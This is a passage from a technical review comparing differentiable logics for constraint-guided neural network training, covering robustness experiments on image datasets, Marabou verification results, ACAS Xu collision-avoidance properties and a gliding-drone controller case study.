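The group constraint contains both "and" and "or", because it requires the total probability of each of six groups of signs to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Unlike in the 2023 preview, each logic used its own "and" and "or", so the results compare whole logics.

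The table compares the 2025 results with those from the July 2024 version. *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, a November 2024 symposium paper by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, gives the 2024 figures for all five logics.

| Logic | 2025: label correct (%) | 2025: random-sample satisfaction (%) | 2025: attack-based satisfaction (%) | 2024: label correct (%) | 2024: "constraint accuracy" (%) |
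|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.66 | 96.64 | 63.61 | 56.73 | 22.15 |
| DL2 | 98.27 | 98.77 | 88.61 | 31.92 | 84.12 |
| Gödel | 98.32 | 98.85 | 93.58 | 34.76 | 99.39 |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05 | 98.95 | 94.21 | 34.13 | 74.54 |
| Product | 98.27 | 98.87 | 92.77 | 28.00 | 79.76 |
| Yager | 98.23 | 99.15 | 93.08 | 33.44 | 90.06 |

In the 2025 comparison, Łukasiewicz came first and DL2 last on attack-based satisfaction. The four fuzzy logics were within 1.5 points of each other, and Flinkow and colleagues did not consider the differences between logics significant. All five logics reduced prediction accuracy by less than one point.

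Łukasiewicz's narrow lead may also come from a flaw in how it handles "or". The rule requires a group total to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. By the published formulas, a total of 0.90 gives the first condition a truth value of about 0.04 and the second 0.96. Łukasiewicz logic adds the two and reaches 1, so the loss is 0 although the total breaks the rule. Gödel logic takes the larger value and keeps a loss of 0.04. The Łukasiewicz loss doesn't guide an attack towards such violations, so the attack may miss some that a Gödel attack would find.

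In the 2024 version, Gödel led by nine points, DL2 was third, and Łukasiewicz was last among the logics. Gödel, Yager and product kept the same relative order in both versions, but the gap between the best and worst logic shrank from 25 points to 6.

The requirement's threshold, the six groups, GradNorm and the 50 epochs stayed the same. Much else changed:

| Setting | 2024 version | 2025 version |
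|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.6 | 16/255, or about 0.063 |
| Network | VGG16, a standard 16-layer design | Convolutional network with a module that learns to realign the picture |
| Attack | PGD | AutoPGD |
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW |
| Learning rate (all experiments) | 0.0001 or 0.00001 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Batch size (all experiments) | 256 or 512 | 1,024 to 4,096 |
| Epoch chosen by | Prediction accuracy × "constraint accuracy" | Prediction accuracy × attack-based satisfaction |

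The most striking change is in the radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.6 can turn any picture of a sign uniformly grey, so the regions around all the signs overlap. The later radius allows only a faint change to a picture.

The 2024 networks had also learnt the signs poorly, and even the baseline labelled only 56.73 per cent correctly. A baseline with the same architecture and dataset reached 94.68 per cent in the same version's robustness experiment. Neither baseline had a constraint loss, so other settings must have caused the difference. A ranking of networks that label about a third of signs correctly may not hold for networks that label 98 per cent correctly.

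The two versions may also report different measures. The 2025 study defines "constraint accuracy" as the share of random samples that satisfy the constraint. The 2024 version uses the term without formally defining it, and the symposium paper explains it only as the percentage of the constraint being satisfied, which could refer to random points or to points found by the attack.

The reversal holds under either reading of the 2024 figures. If they are attack-based, Łukasiewicz moved from last to first and Gödel from first to second. If they come from random samples, Łukasiewicz moved from last to second, behind Yager, and Gödel from first to fourth. The comparison can't show which of the changed settings caused the reversal, because Flinkow and colleagues changed them all together.

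The 2024 version also tested the group constraint on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, with a radius of 0.2 and a looser threshold of 0.09. Product logic had the highest "constraint accuracy", at 72.75 per cent. Łukasiewicz had 14.41 per cent, well below the baseline's 45.49, though its prediction accuracy was slightly higher than the baseline's. Product logic had come fourth on the traffic signs, so its rank changed with the dataset and settings even within one version.

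### If-then rules on digits and CIFAR-10

Flinkow and colleagues compared implications on two constraints, after 10 epochs of training on the data alone. The first, for MNIST, requires that if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. A second rule swaps even and odd. The radius was 0.4.

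The second constraint is the class-similarity constraint from the preview, now with a radius of 24/255 (about 0.094) on CIFAR-10.

| Implication | Even–odd, MNIST: label correct (%) | Even–odd: attack-based satisfaction (%) | Class similarity, CIFAR-10: label correct (%) | Class similarity: random-sample satisfaction (%) | Class similarity: attack-based satisfaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
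| Baseline | 91.43 | 25.18 | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 |
| DL2 | 91.50 | 72.39 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 |
| Gödel | 91.66 | 89.47 | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 90.41 | 77.59 | 13.93 | 99.38 | 21.79 |
| Łukasiewicz | 90.83 | 99.93 | 18.66 | 99.97 | 97.07 |
| Goguen | 91.00 | 48.27 | 52.50 | 97.65 | 79.65 |
| Reichenbach | 91.10 | 99.94 | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 90.97 | 99.72 | 16.05 | 99.21 | 9.54 |
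| Yager | 90.70 | 99.57 | 16.59 | 99.47 | 24.60 |

Reichenbach's implication came first on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 its attack-based satisfaction was far below the baseline's, and it labelled only 13 per cent of pictures correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10 per cent. Łukasiewicz had the highest satisfaction on CIFAR-10, but its network was of little use because its accuracy was only 18.66 per cent. Only DL2 improved on the baseline's accuracy there, and it also raised attack-based satisfaction by 25 points.

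The collapse happens because an if-then rule with a false premise holds *vacuously*, whatever its conclusion. For example, the premise of the class-similarity rule for dogs is that the network gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.1. A network can therefore satisfy the rule by keeping that probability below 0.1, even when the picture shows a dog. Five of the seven fuzzy implications led networks to satisfy rules this way, leaving them with accuracies between 13 and 19 per cent.

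On the digits, the networks found a similar way out without losing accuracy. Under Łukasiewicz, Yager and both Reichenbach implications, the first rule's premise was always true and the second's always false. By the printed formulas, this means that the even digits always had a total of at least 0.6 and the odd digits never did. (Flinkow and colleagues describe the totals the other way round, which does not fit their formula.)

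Suppose such a network is given an image of a 7 and assigns a probability of 0.25 to "7", 0.15 to each of the five even digits, and 0 to the other odd digits. The even total of 0.75 is exactly three times the odd total, so the first rule holds. The second rule holds vacuously. The label is also correct, because 7 has the highest single probability. But the constraint was meant to teach the network that a 7 resembles other odd digits, and this network gives all the remaining probability to even ones. Satisfaction above 99 per cent therefore does not show that a network has learnt the intended resemblance.

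Gödel's CIFAR-10 figure has a different problem, which is that the attack missed violations near at least a fifth of the pictures. The attack found violations for only 14 per cent of pictures, while single random draws broke the constraint for 35 per cent. An attack that found every violation would have put Gödel's satisfaction below 66 per cent. Gödel's first place on CIFAR-10 relies on this attack, because the study ranks the logics by prediction accuracy multiplied by attack-based satisfaction.

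The implication results also changed between versions. *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning with Logical Constraints in Practice* (Flinkow, 2024) presents the full 2024 table for class similarity on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.6. Łukasiewicz had the highest "constraint accuracy", 97.38 per cent, and a prediction accuracy of 54.34 per cent, five points below the baseline. DL2 had the lowest prediction accuracy, 30.13 per cent. In 2025, DL2 had the highest prediction accuracy, and Łukasiewicz's was one of those that collapsed.

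### The Marabou experiment

For verification, Flinkow and colleagues used strong classification robustness on MNIST, which requires the raw score of the correct class to stay at or above 3. They trained one network on the data alone, one with DL2 and one with fuzzy logic, using a radius of 0.4 for the constraint. Each network had two small convolutional layers followed by layers of 16 and 10 units. They then ran Marabou on 500 randomly chosen test images at five radii, with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

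Because this requirement is also a single comparison, the experiment tests DL2 on its own and the four fuzzy logics only as a group.

The first three result columns show the published shares, which exclude queries that timed out. The last two show counts out of 500, calculated from the published fractions.

| Radius | Baseline, verified (%) | DL2, verified (%) | Fuzzy, verified (%) | DL2: proved / refuted / unknown | Fuzzy: proved / refuted / unknown |
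|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.87 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 92.98 | 92.70 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 55.29 | 52.16 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 33.91 | 27.18 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20.51 | 9.22 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

At a radius of 0.2, training with either kind of logic increased the number of pictures for which Marabou proved the constraint, from 3 with the baseline network to 384 with DL2 and 368 with fuzzy logic. Prediction accuracy fell from 96.50 per cent to 93.07 with DL2 and 94.87 with fuzzy logic. At the training radius of 0.4, however, Marabou proved the constraint for few pictures. In a later poster, Flinkow and colleagues concluded that such training gives some formal guarantees but not strong ones.

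At every radius from 0.2 upwards, Marabou proved the constraint for more pictures with the DL2 network than with the fuzzy logic network, and at 0.4 it did so for almost three times as many. But it found counterexamples for about as many pictures with both networks, and at 0.4 it found slightly more for DL2. The fuzzy logic network had fewer proofs at 0.4 because more of its queries ended without an answer. Depending on the unanswered queries, the constraint holds at that radius for between 14.6 and 43.4 per cent of pictures with DL2, and between 5.4 and 46.8 per cent with fuzzy logic. It is useful that Marabou could prove the DL2 network correct more often within 30 seconds, but the results don't show whether that network also satisfies the constraint more often. With only one network per method, another training run could also change the order.

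Both methods scored 100 per cent on the attack-based measure, but at the same radius Marabou found counterexamples for more than half of the 500 images with each network. The attack missed all of them, partly because a satisfied comparison has a loss of 0 and no gradient to follow. The baseline scored 79.68 per cent on the attack-based measure, although Marabou refuted the constraint for every image. Flinkow and colleagues attribute that high score to the constraint, which a network can satisfy by giving every class a score above 3. This can't explain the gap between the attack's results and Marabou's, because both checked the same constraint.

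The fuzzy rule for comparisons divides the shortfall by the sum of the two numbers' sizes, which makes the loss flat here wherever the correct class has a negative score. If the score is −2, for example, the shortfall from 3 is 5 and the sum of the sizes is also 5, so the loss is 1, as it is at every other negative score. DL2's loss keeps a slope of 1 at these scores. The problem does not occur in standard robustness, where neither number can be negative. It may have contributed to fuzzy logic's smaller number of proofs, but Flinkow and colleagues did not test this. They also did not verify the standard robustness networks on which fuzzy logic had done better.

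## Aircraft controllers: the drone study and the ACAS Xu question

The image requirements in the 2025 comparison apply to small regions around individual pictures. A requirement on an aircraft controller usually covers a range of sensor readings, even if the training data contain no example from it. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, describe the original system as a lookup table that ranks five actions in 120 million states. Small aircraft have little room to store such a table, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

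A network receives five readings: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The controller selects the advisory with the lowest score.

### What an ACAS Xu property requires

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a forerunner of Marabou. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is dangerously near, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in this region:

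| Reading | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Bearing of the intruder (radians) | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Heading of the intruder (radians) | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 980 | 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 | 1,200 |

Property 3 has no upper bound for the last three readings, so the table uses the upper bounds from property 7. At these speeds, the aircraft would close the gap in less than a second.

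Unlike classification robustness, property 3 needs neither a data point at the centre of its region nor a correct label. A single proof covers every encounter in the region, so the result is one answer per network rather than a percentage of test inputs verified. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

The property also leaves the network a choice, because any of the four turns is acceptable. If each name stands for that advisory's score, the output condition is

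weak left < clear of conflict, or weak right < clear of conflict, or strong left < clear of conflict, or strong right < clear of conflict.

Property 1 limits only one score, so it could not distinguish the four fuzzy logics. Some of the other properties use "and". Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, which takes four comparisons that must all hold.

The logics could give very different losses for a disjunction like the one in property 3. Suppose a network wrongly gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, 10, and gives the four turns 11, 12, 14 and 15. DL2 multiplies the four violations, so its loss is 1 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 40. Under the 2025 comparison's fuzzy rule for inequalities, the four parts have truth values of 0.95, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.80. Gödel logic takes the highest, so its loss is about 0.05, while product logic has a loss of only 0.00014. Łukasiewicz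 logic and Yager logic with exponent 2 both reach full truth, so their loss is 0 and training would not correct the network. DL2's weakness is that its loss depends on the scale of the scores, and dividing them all by ten would divide the loss by 10,000. A different rule for scoring inequalities could change these results.

### Turning a condition into a box

In their framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues extended the training method to requirements of the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where P describes the input region and Q the permitted outputs. The logic translates only Q into a loss. P becomes a *hyper-rectangle*, a box with separate lower and upper bounds for each coordinate.

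A bound on one reading gives a box limited in that coordinate and spanning the full permitted range in all others. "And" takes the intersection of two boxes, "or" their union, and "not" the complement. The cube around a picture is a special case where each pixel stays within ε of its original brightness, with the bounds cut off at 0 and 1.

Property 6 of ACAS Xu covers distant intruders with a bearing of at least 0.7 or at most −0.7 radians, which makes two separate boxes. The software stores one lower and one upper bound per coordinate, which can describe only one box, so a developer would presumably have to train on the two boxes as separate requirements.

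PGD searches a box the same way it searches a cube, except that each coordinate has its own limits, so it moves a distance of 1,805 feet back to the 1,800-foot limit. The readings need a common scale because a step of 1 is tiny for a distance in feet but more than eight times the width of the bearing range in property 3.

Flinkow and colleagues illustrate the method with property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest (worst) score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The box printed in their paper uses the intruder's maximum speed, 60 feet per second, as a minimum, so it contains the fast intruders instead of the slow ones. They did not train a network on this example. It would also have been an odd target, because Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked and later judged the behaviour acceptable.

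### The MNIST result

Flinkow and colleagues first tested the framework on MNIST with standard robustness, using a radius of 0.3 and allowing each output to change by at most 0.05. They used random samples and an attack to measure constraint satisfaction, and did not run a verifier.

| Measure (%) | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| Random-sample satisfaction | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
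| Attack-based satisfaction | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

In the 2025 comparison, fuzzy logic led DL2 by almost 13 points on attack-based satisfaction for the same kind of requirement on the same dataset, with a radius of 0.4 and a limit of 0.1. Here the two are level, and the DL2 network's accuracy on the digits is almost 11 points higher. Fuzzy logic's lead on standard robustness therefore did not hold under different settings, although both studies report single runs.

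### The glider-drone controller

Because the ACAS Xu training data are not public, Flinkow and colleagues used a simulated drone as their main case study. The drone glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its controller is a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The network receives six readings (two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical positions) and returns a position for the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. The drone should follow the line y = −x, descending one metre for every metre it travels forward.

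Flinkow and colleagues trained controllers for four properties:

1. If the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which makes it pitch down.
2. If it is within 2 metres of the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If it is at most 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187, which makes it pitch up.
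4. If it is within 2 metres of the line, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input. This is called Lipschitz robustness.

They trained with all five logics only on property 2, and with just DL2 and a single fuzzy version on the other properties. The prediction error in the table is the root mean squared error, in units of 0.0001.

| Property | Training | Prediction error | Random-sample satisfaction (%) | Attack-based satisfaction (%) |
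|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 3.6 | 96.88 | 34.38 |
| 1 | DL2 | 6.6 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| 1 | Fuzzy logic | 6.9 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| 2 | Baseline | 3.6 | 23.44 | 0.00 |
| 2 | DL2 | 10.4 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
| 2 | Gödel | 10.8 | 100.00 | 82.81 |
| 2 | Łukasiewicz | 10.8 | 100.00 | 82.81 |
| 2 | Product | 10.8 | 100.00 | 82.81 |
| 2 | Yager | 11.2 | 100.00 | 85.94 |
| 3 | Baseline | 3.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
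| 3 | DL2 | 12.3 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
| 3 | Fuzzy logic | 11.6 | 100.00 | 92.19 |
| 4 | Baseline | 3.6 | 57.81 | 0.00 |
| 4 | DL2 | 18.5 | 100.00 | 71.88 |
| 4 | Fuzzy logic | 21.7 | 100.00 | 93.75 |

Property 2 joins two comparisons with "and", but it cannot distinguish the fuzzy logics. An output can't be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so at least one comparison always has a truth value of 1. Every t-norm then gives the truth value of the other comparison, so all four fuzzy logics have the same loss here, which explains why three of them have identical results.

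Yager's slightly higher score must come from chance or a detail of the software. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 test points, so Yager's lead is two of them.

DL2's lead on this property is larger, at eight test points over Gödel, but the difference between the logics can't easily explain that either. DL2's loss is the amount v by which the output misses its range. The fuzzy loss is v divided by the sum of the output and the bound it breaks, and that sum stays between about 0.365 and 0.383 for any normal output. The fuzzy loss is therefore about 2.7 times the DL2 loss. Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm in this study too, and it cancels a constant factor. The losses differ more if the outputs are far outside the normal range, as they may be early in training.

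DL2's success also confirms that the software uses a sum for DL2's "and", not the product printed in the paper. One of the two violations is always 0, so a product would make the loss for property 2 always 0, and training could not have raised satisfaction from 0 to 95 per cent.

The two comparison rules do differ on property 4. Suppose the output changes by 0.6 times the change in the input, twice the permitted rate. The fuzzy loss is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.33, however far apart the two inputs are. DL2's loss is 0.3 times the distance between them, so it is almost zero when the inputs are close together. This may be why fuzzy logic did 14 test points better on this property.

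A controller can satisfy the properties without being useful. One that always returned 0.187 would satisfy all four without steering the drone. The trained networks lost some accuracy, with prediction error rising from 3 per cent of the output range for the baseline to 18 per cent for fuzzy logic on property 4.

The boxes also distort the properties. In a box, the limits on the drone's height cannot depend on its horizontal position, as "above the line" requires, so Flinkow and colleagues set them using the horizontal position of the original data point. For a data point at x = 10, property 1 then applies to every height of at least −8. By the printed definition, the horizontal position can still vary, so the box includes a drone at x = 1 and y = −5. The property requires that drone to pitch down even though it is 4 metres below the line.

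### Verified results for the drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues ran Marabou on controllers for the same drone, including some trained with DL2 and Gödel logic. Marabou accepts conditions that link two readings, so they could verify "above the line" as intended. They looked for the smallest distance from the line, in metres, at which Marabou could prove each property. For the first two properties, a smaller distance means a better controller.

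| Property | Data only | Adversarial training | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line by at least this distance: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Below the line by at least this distance: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Above the line by at most this distance, pitching down quickly and moving fast: pitch up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial training in the table uses an attack to make the output smoother, without a differentiable logic.

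Most of these figures don't help compare the logics. In the input ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list, no drone can be more than 45.91 metres above the line or 41.20 metres below it. If Kessler and colleagues used the same ranges, the figures of 46 and 42 describe regions that contain no inputs, so any controller passes. Marabou proved the last property for all the networks at every distance tried, including the network trained on data alone. But in the framework paper, the baseline violated the corresponding property at every random sample, so results for one drone network may not carry over to another.

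The remaining comparison is on the first property, with 27 metres for Gödel and 30 for DL2. The property's output condition is a single comparison, so any of the four fuzzy logics could have replaced Gödel, and the gap comes from one network per logic. Kessler and colleagues trained both networks for a distance of 2 metres, but Marabou could not prove the property for either network at that distance. They caution that they did not fully investigate this kind of training, partly because the networks differed in structure and they had unresolved problems with Marabou.

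### ACAS Xu without its training data

No published study appears to have trained ACAS Xu-style networks under two or more of these logics and then verified them, so there is no basis for ranking the logics on such properties. Kheterpal and Jeannin planned a similar experiment that would add a penalty for unsafe advice to the loss. They named differentiable logics as a possible way to write the penalty, but reported no results. The annual verification competition still uses ACAS Xu, with 186 combinations of network and property in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). But the 45 ACAS Xu networks are fixed, so the competition compares verifiers, not training methods.

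Researchers don't have the original data, so they have to make their own. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses random inputs and takes the original networks' scores as the correct answers. This copies the networks' faults into the data. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that 36 of the 45 original networks break at least one of their properties. Where the copied answers are unsafe, the prediction loss conflicts with the constraint loss, and the outcome depends heavily on how the two are weighted. Correcting a fault also lowers a network's measured accuracy, because the network no longer agrees with the original. The 2023 study avoids part of this problem by leaving known violations out of its accuracy test.

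Substitute data also make results from different groups hard to compare, since each group may sample different inputs. A single study could still compare the logics fairly by training networks with each one on the same substitute set. Training has already produced safe ACAS Xu networks with a method called ART, which is not one of the logics compared here. It produced 45 safe networks but reduced accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points.

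Another option is to replace ACAS Xu with an open-source alternative. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced two, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, its counterpart for larger aircraft. Anyone can generate their advisory tables and train new networks on them, so the networks trained with each logic would all learn from the same correct answers.

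## The 2026 Marabou study on image classifiers

Flinkow and colleagues published a verified comparison of these logics for image classifiers in May 2026, but none exists for ACAS Xu. Unlike the earlier Marabou experiments, the 2026 study includes requirements with "and", on which the four fuzzy logics can differ. It also adds STL and QLL. Flinkow lists the paper as a preprint, among work in submission or in preparation. The team proposes QLL in the same paper, so it was testing its own logic against the others.

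### How STL and QLL work

Values in both logics can be any real number. STL originally treats positive numbers as true, but the 2026 study flips its sign so that both logics produce a loss. A value of 0 or below means the requirement holds, and lower values mean a wider margin. Both translate "x ≤ y" as x − y. If the correct class leads a rival by 2, the comparison has the value −2, whereas DL2 gives 0 for any lead.

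QLL's connectives are:

- "x and y" = (1/p) · log(e^(px) + e^(py))
- "x or y" = −(1/p) · log(e^(−px) + e^(−py))
- "not x" = −x
- "if x then y" = y − x

Here p is a positive parameter. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and "or" approaches the smaller. The slope of "and" in x is e^(px) / (e^(px) + e^(py)). Its slopes in x and y are never 0 and always add up to 1.

Suppose one part of a conjunction is violated by 2 and the other holds with a margin of 1, so x = 2 and y = −1. With p = 1, the loss is 2.05 and the slopes are 0.95 and 0.05, so training acts mainly on the violated part. If both parts hold, with margins of 1 and 3, the loss is −0.87 and the slopes are 0.88 and 0.12. Training still widens the margins, and the larger slope identifies the part closer to failing, which an attack can use.

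QLL's smooth "and" is stricter than the exact one because, for n parts, it exceeds the largest loss by up to log(n)/p. At p = 1, two parts that each hold with a margin of 0.1 give a loss of 0.59, so QLL treats a satisfied conjunction as violated. The smooth "or" is too lenient. Two parts that each fail by 0.1 give a loss of −0.04 at p = 5, which counts as satisfied. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a QLL value is at most 0 exactly when the formula is true, but their proof covers only the limiting case with the exact maximum and minimum, not the smooth connectives used in training.

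When every part holds, STL's "and" takes a weighted average of the margins. The narrowest margin has the most weight, and the weights fall exponentially as the margins widen. When at least one part fails, "and" takes the worst violation and reduces it somewhat if other parts are only a little better. A parameter ν controls how quickly the weights fall. As ν grows, "and" approaches the value of the worst part. "Or" negates every part, applies "and", and negates the result.

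This average can fall when one part improves. With ν = 5, parts that hold by 1 and 2 have a combined margin of 1.007. If the second part improves to 3, the combined margin falls to 1.000. STL still counts as shadow-lifting because the formal definition applies only to points where all the parts are equal.

By the theorem of Varnai and Dimarogonas, each logic lacks some algebraic property. In STL, the result of a conjunction depends on how its parts are grouped, so they all have to be processed together. Grouping doesn't matter in QLL, but the value of "x and x" is higher than that of x by log(2)/p.

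### One setup for every logic

Flinkow and colleagues trained five networks per logic from different random seeds, and they report the mean and standard deviation. The 2023 and 2025 comparisons reported no such spread. The networks are the small convolutional ones described earlier, which trained for 100 epochs on batches of 512 pictures. AutoPGD searched for violations with 20 steps and 2 restarts. The weight on the constraint loss was

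λ = 0.5 · (size of the prediction loss's gradient) / (size of the constraint loss's gradient)

The study used the same factor of 0.5, which the paper calls α, for every logic and didn't tune any setting for a particular logic. It therefore avoids the 2023 problem of a grid search that served some logics better than others, though the shared settings may still suit one logic more than another. The formula also can't help where a loss is completely flat, because multiplying a gradient of 0 by any weight still gives 0.

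Marabou then checked a fixed random subset of the test pictures, with 30 seconds for each. Nearly all the published means for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that Marabou checked 100 pictures for each of the five networks. Verification for the whole study took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training. The number of queries that finish in 30 seconds also depends on the machine. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou runs on ordinary processors and can split a query into parts that it solves in parallel.

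### Classification robustness on MNIST

The networks in this table were trained to keep the correct digit's score the highest, with a radius of 0.2. Yager's exponent is 2, and ν and p are both 5. The rows are sorted by the own-loss attack, and every figure in the table is a percentage.

| Training | Label correct | Random-sample satisfaction | Passes own-loss attack | Passes attack with QLL's loss | Verified | Unknown |
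|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |
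| Baseline | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Marabou did not prove the requirement for any picture with any of the four fuzzy logics, even though their t-norms have very different slopes. It found a counterexample for more than 99 per cent of the pictures. At most 0.5 per cent of those queries ended without an answer, so timeouts don't explain the result.

DL2's average of 10.4 per cent comes almost entirely from one network. Five results that cannot be negative and have a mean of 10.4 can have a standard deviation of at most about 23, and the reported one is 21.6. One DL2 network must therefore have had between 46 and 49 per cent of its pictures verified, while the other four averaged about 1 per cent. The best DL2 network did about as well as the average QLL network.

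Many queries for DL2 and QLL reached the time limit, but these unanswered queries are unlikely to account for QLL's lead in the averages. With DL2, the attack using QLL's loss found violations for about 77 per cent of test digits, so at most about 23 per cent could satisfy the requirement. With QLL, Marabou proved that 46 per cent satisfy it. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the attack used the full test set and Marabou used a subset.

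Flinkow and colleagues also verified the same networks at half the training radius, 0.1. QLL rose to 88.2 ± 2.7 per cent and DL2 to 38.6 ± 40.9 per cent. The fuzzy logics stayed at 0, with between 4.8 and 15.8 per cent of their queries unanswered, so their failure at the larger radius was not due only to its difficulty.

### Why the attack nearly reverses the order

Gödel logic ranks first and QLL last under the own-loss attack, but QLL ranks first in Marabou's verification results and Gödel logic ties for last. A developer who relied on the attack results would have chosen the network trained with Gödel logic, which Marabou could not verify for any picture.

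In *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, a workshop talk two months before the preprint, Flinkow and Monahan (2026) traced the problem to DL2's flat loss on satisfied constraints, which had already weakened the attack in the 2025 Marabou experiment. The fuzzy losses are also flat on satisfied constraints. About 95 per cent of random points around a digit satisfy the requirement, so the attack usually starts where the loss is flat. The table fits this explanation well. On the fuzzy networks, the 20-step own-loss attacks found violations for 5 to 8 per cent of digits, which was hardly better than single random draws, which broke the requirement about 5 per cent of the time.

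QLL's loss still has a slope when the requirement holds, so the attack has something to follow. If the correct digit leads its closest rival by 2 and the other classes are far behind, the slope with p = 5 is only about 0.00005. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so a tiny slope guides the attack as well as a steep one. This attack found violations for 99.7 per cent of digits with the Gödel networks.

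The same weakness affects training, which uses the attack to find examples of violations. By the end, the fuzzy-logic networks had almost the same accuracy, random-sample satisfaction and resistance to QLL's attack as the baseline.

Flat losses don't explain every row. STL's loss still has a slope when a requirement holds, yet the attack using that loss found violations for only about a third of the digits, while the attack using QLL's loss found them for more than nine in ten. DL2's loss is as flat as the fuzzy losses when a requirement holds, but one of the five networks trained with it still learnt to resist attacks.

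The attack with QLL's loss ranks the logics in almost the same order as Marabou, with QLL first, DL2 second and the fuzzy logics near 0. Its results may still be biased for or against QLL's networks, because they were trained against the same kind of attack. Marabou's proofs avoid this bias because they do not use any logic's loss.

### QLL and ordinary adversarial training

For classification robustness, QLL's loss is close to a familiar formula. Write s_i for the score of class i and s_c for the score of the correct class. The requirement compares the correct class with all ten classes, including itself, so the QLL loss is

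(1/p) · log(sum over all i of e^(p · (s_i − s_c)))

With p = 1, this is cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers and the one used in this study. With p = 5, it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by 5. The usual form of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, trains a network on the cross-entropy at the worst point an attack can find. For this requirement, training with QLL therefore combines ordinary training with rescaled adversarial training.

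Comparing the correct class with itself always gives 0, which adds a constant 1 to the sum inside the logarithm. This keeps the loss above 0, so it levels off as the correct class's score rises further above the others, instead of falling without limit. With one rival class and p = 1, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(s_i − s_c)), the same curve that Flinkow and Monahan proposed in March as a replacement for DL2's comparison.

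Flinkow and colleagues left the self-comparison out of the STL version because it would be harmful there. STL's "and" is exactly 0 whenever its worst part is 0, so the loss would go flat as soon as the other nine comparisons held.

The study has no network trained with plain adversarial training. Its baseline was trained without adversarial examples, so QLL's 46-point lead over it combines the effect of training on the worst points found by an attack with the effect of using QLL to measure the error there. The DL2 and fuzzy-logic networks were also trained on points from an attack, so their results show that the choice of loss matters a great deal. But ordinary cross-entropy at such points might have matched QLL on this requirement.

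### The same requirement on Fashion-MNIST

On Fashion-MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues tested classification robustness with DL2, STL and QLL but not with the fuzzy logics. The training radius was again 0.2. The table gives mean percentages.

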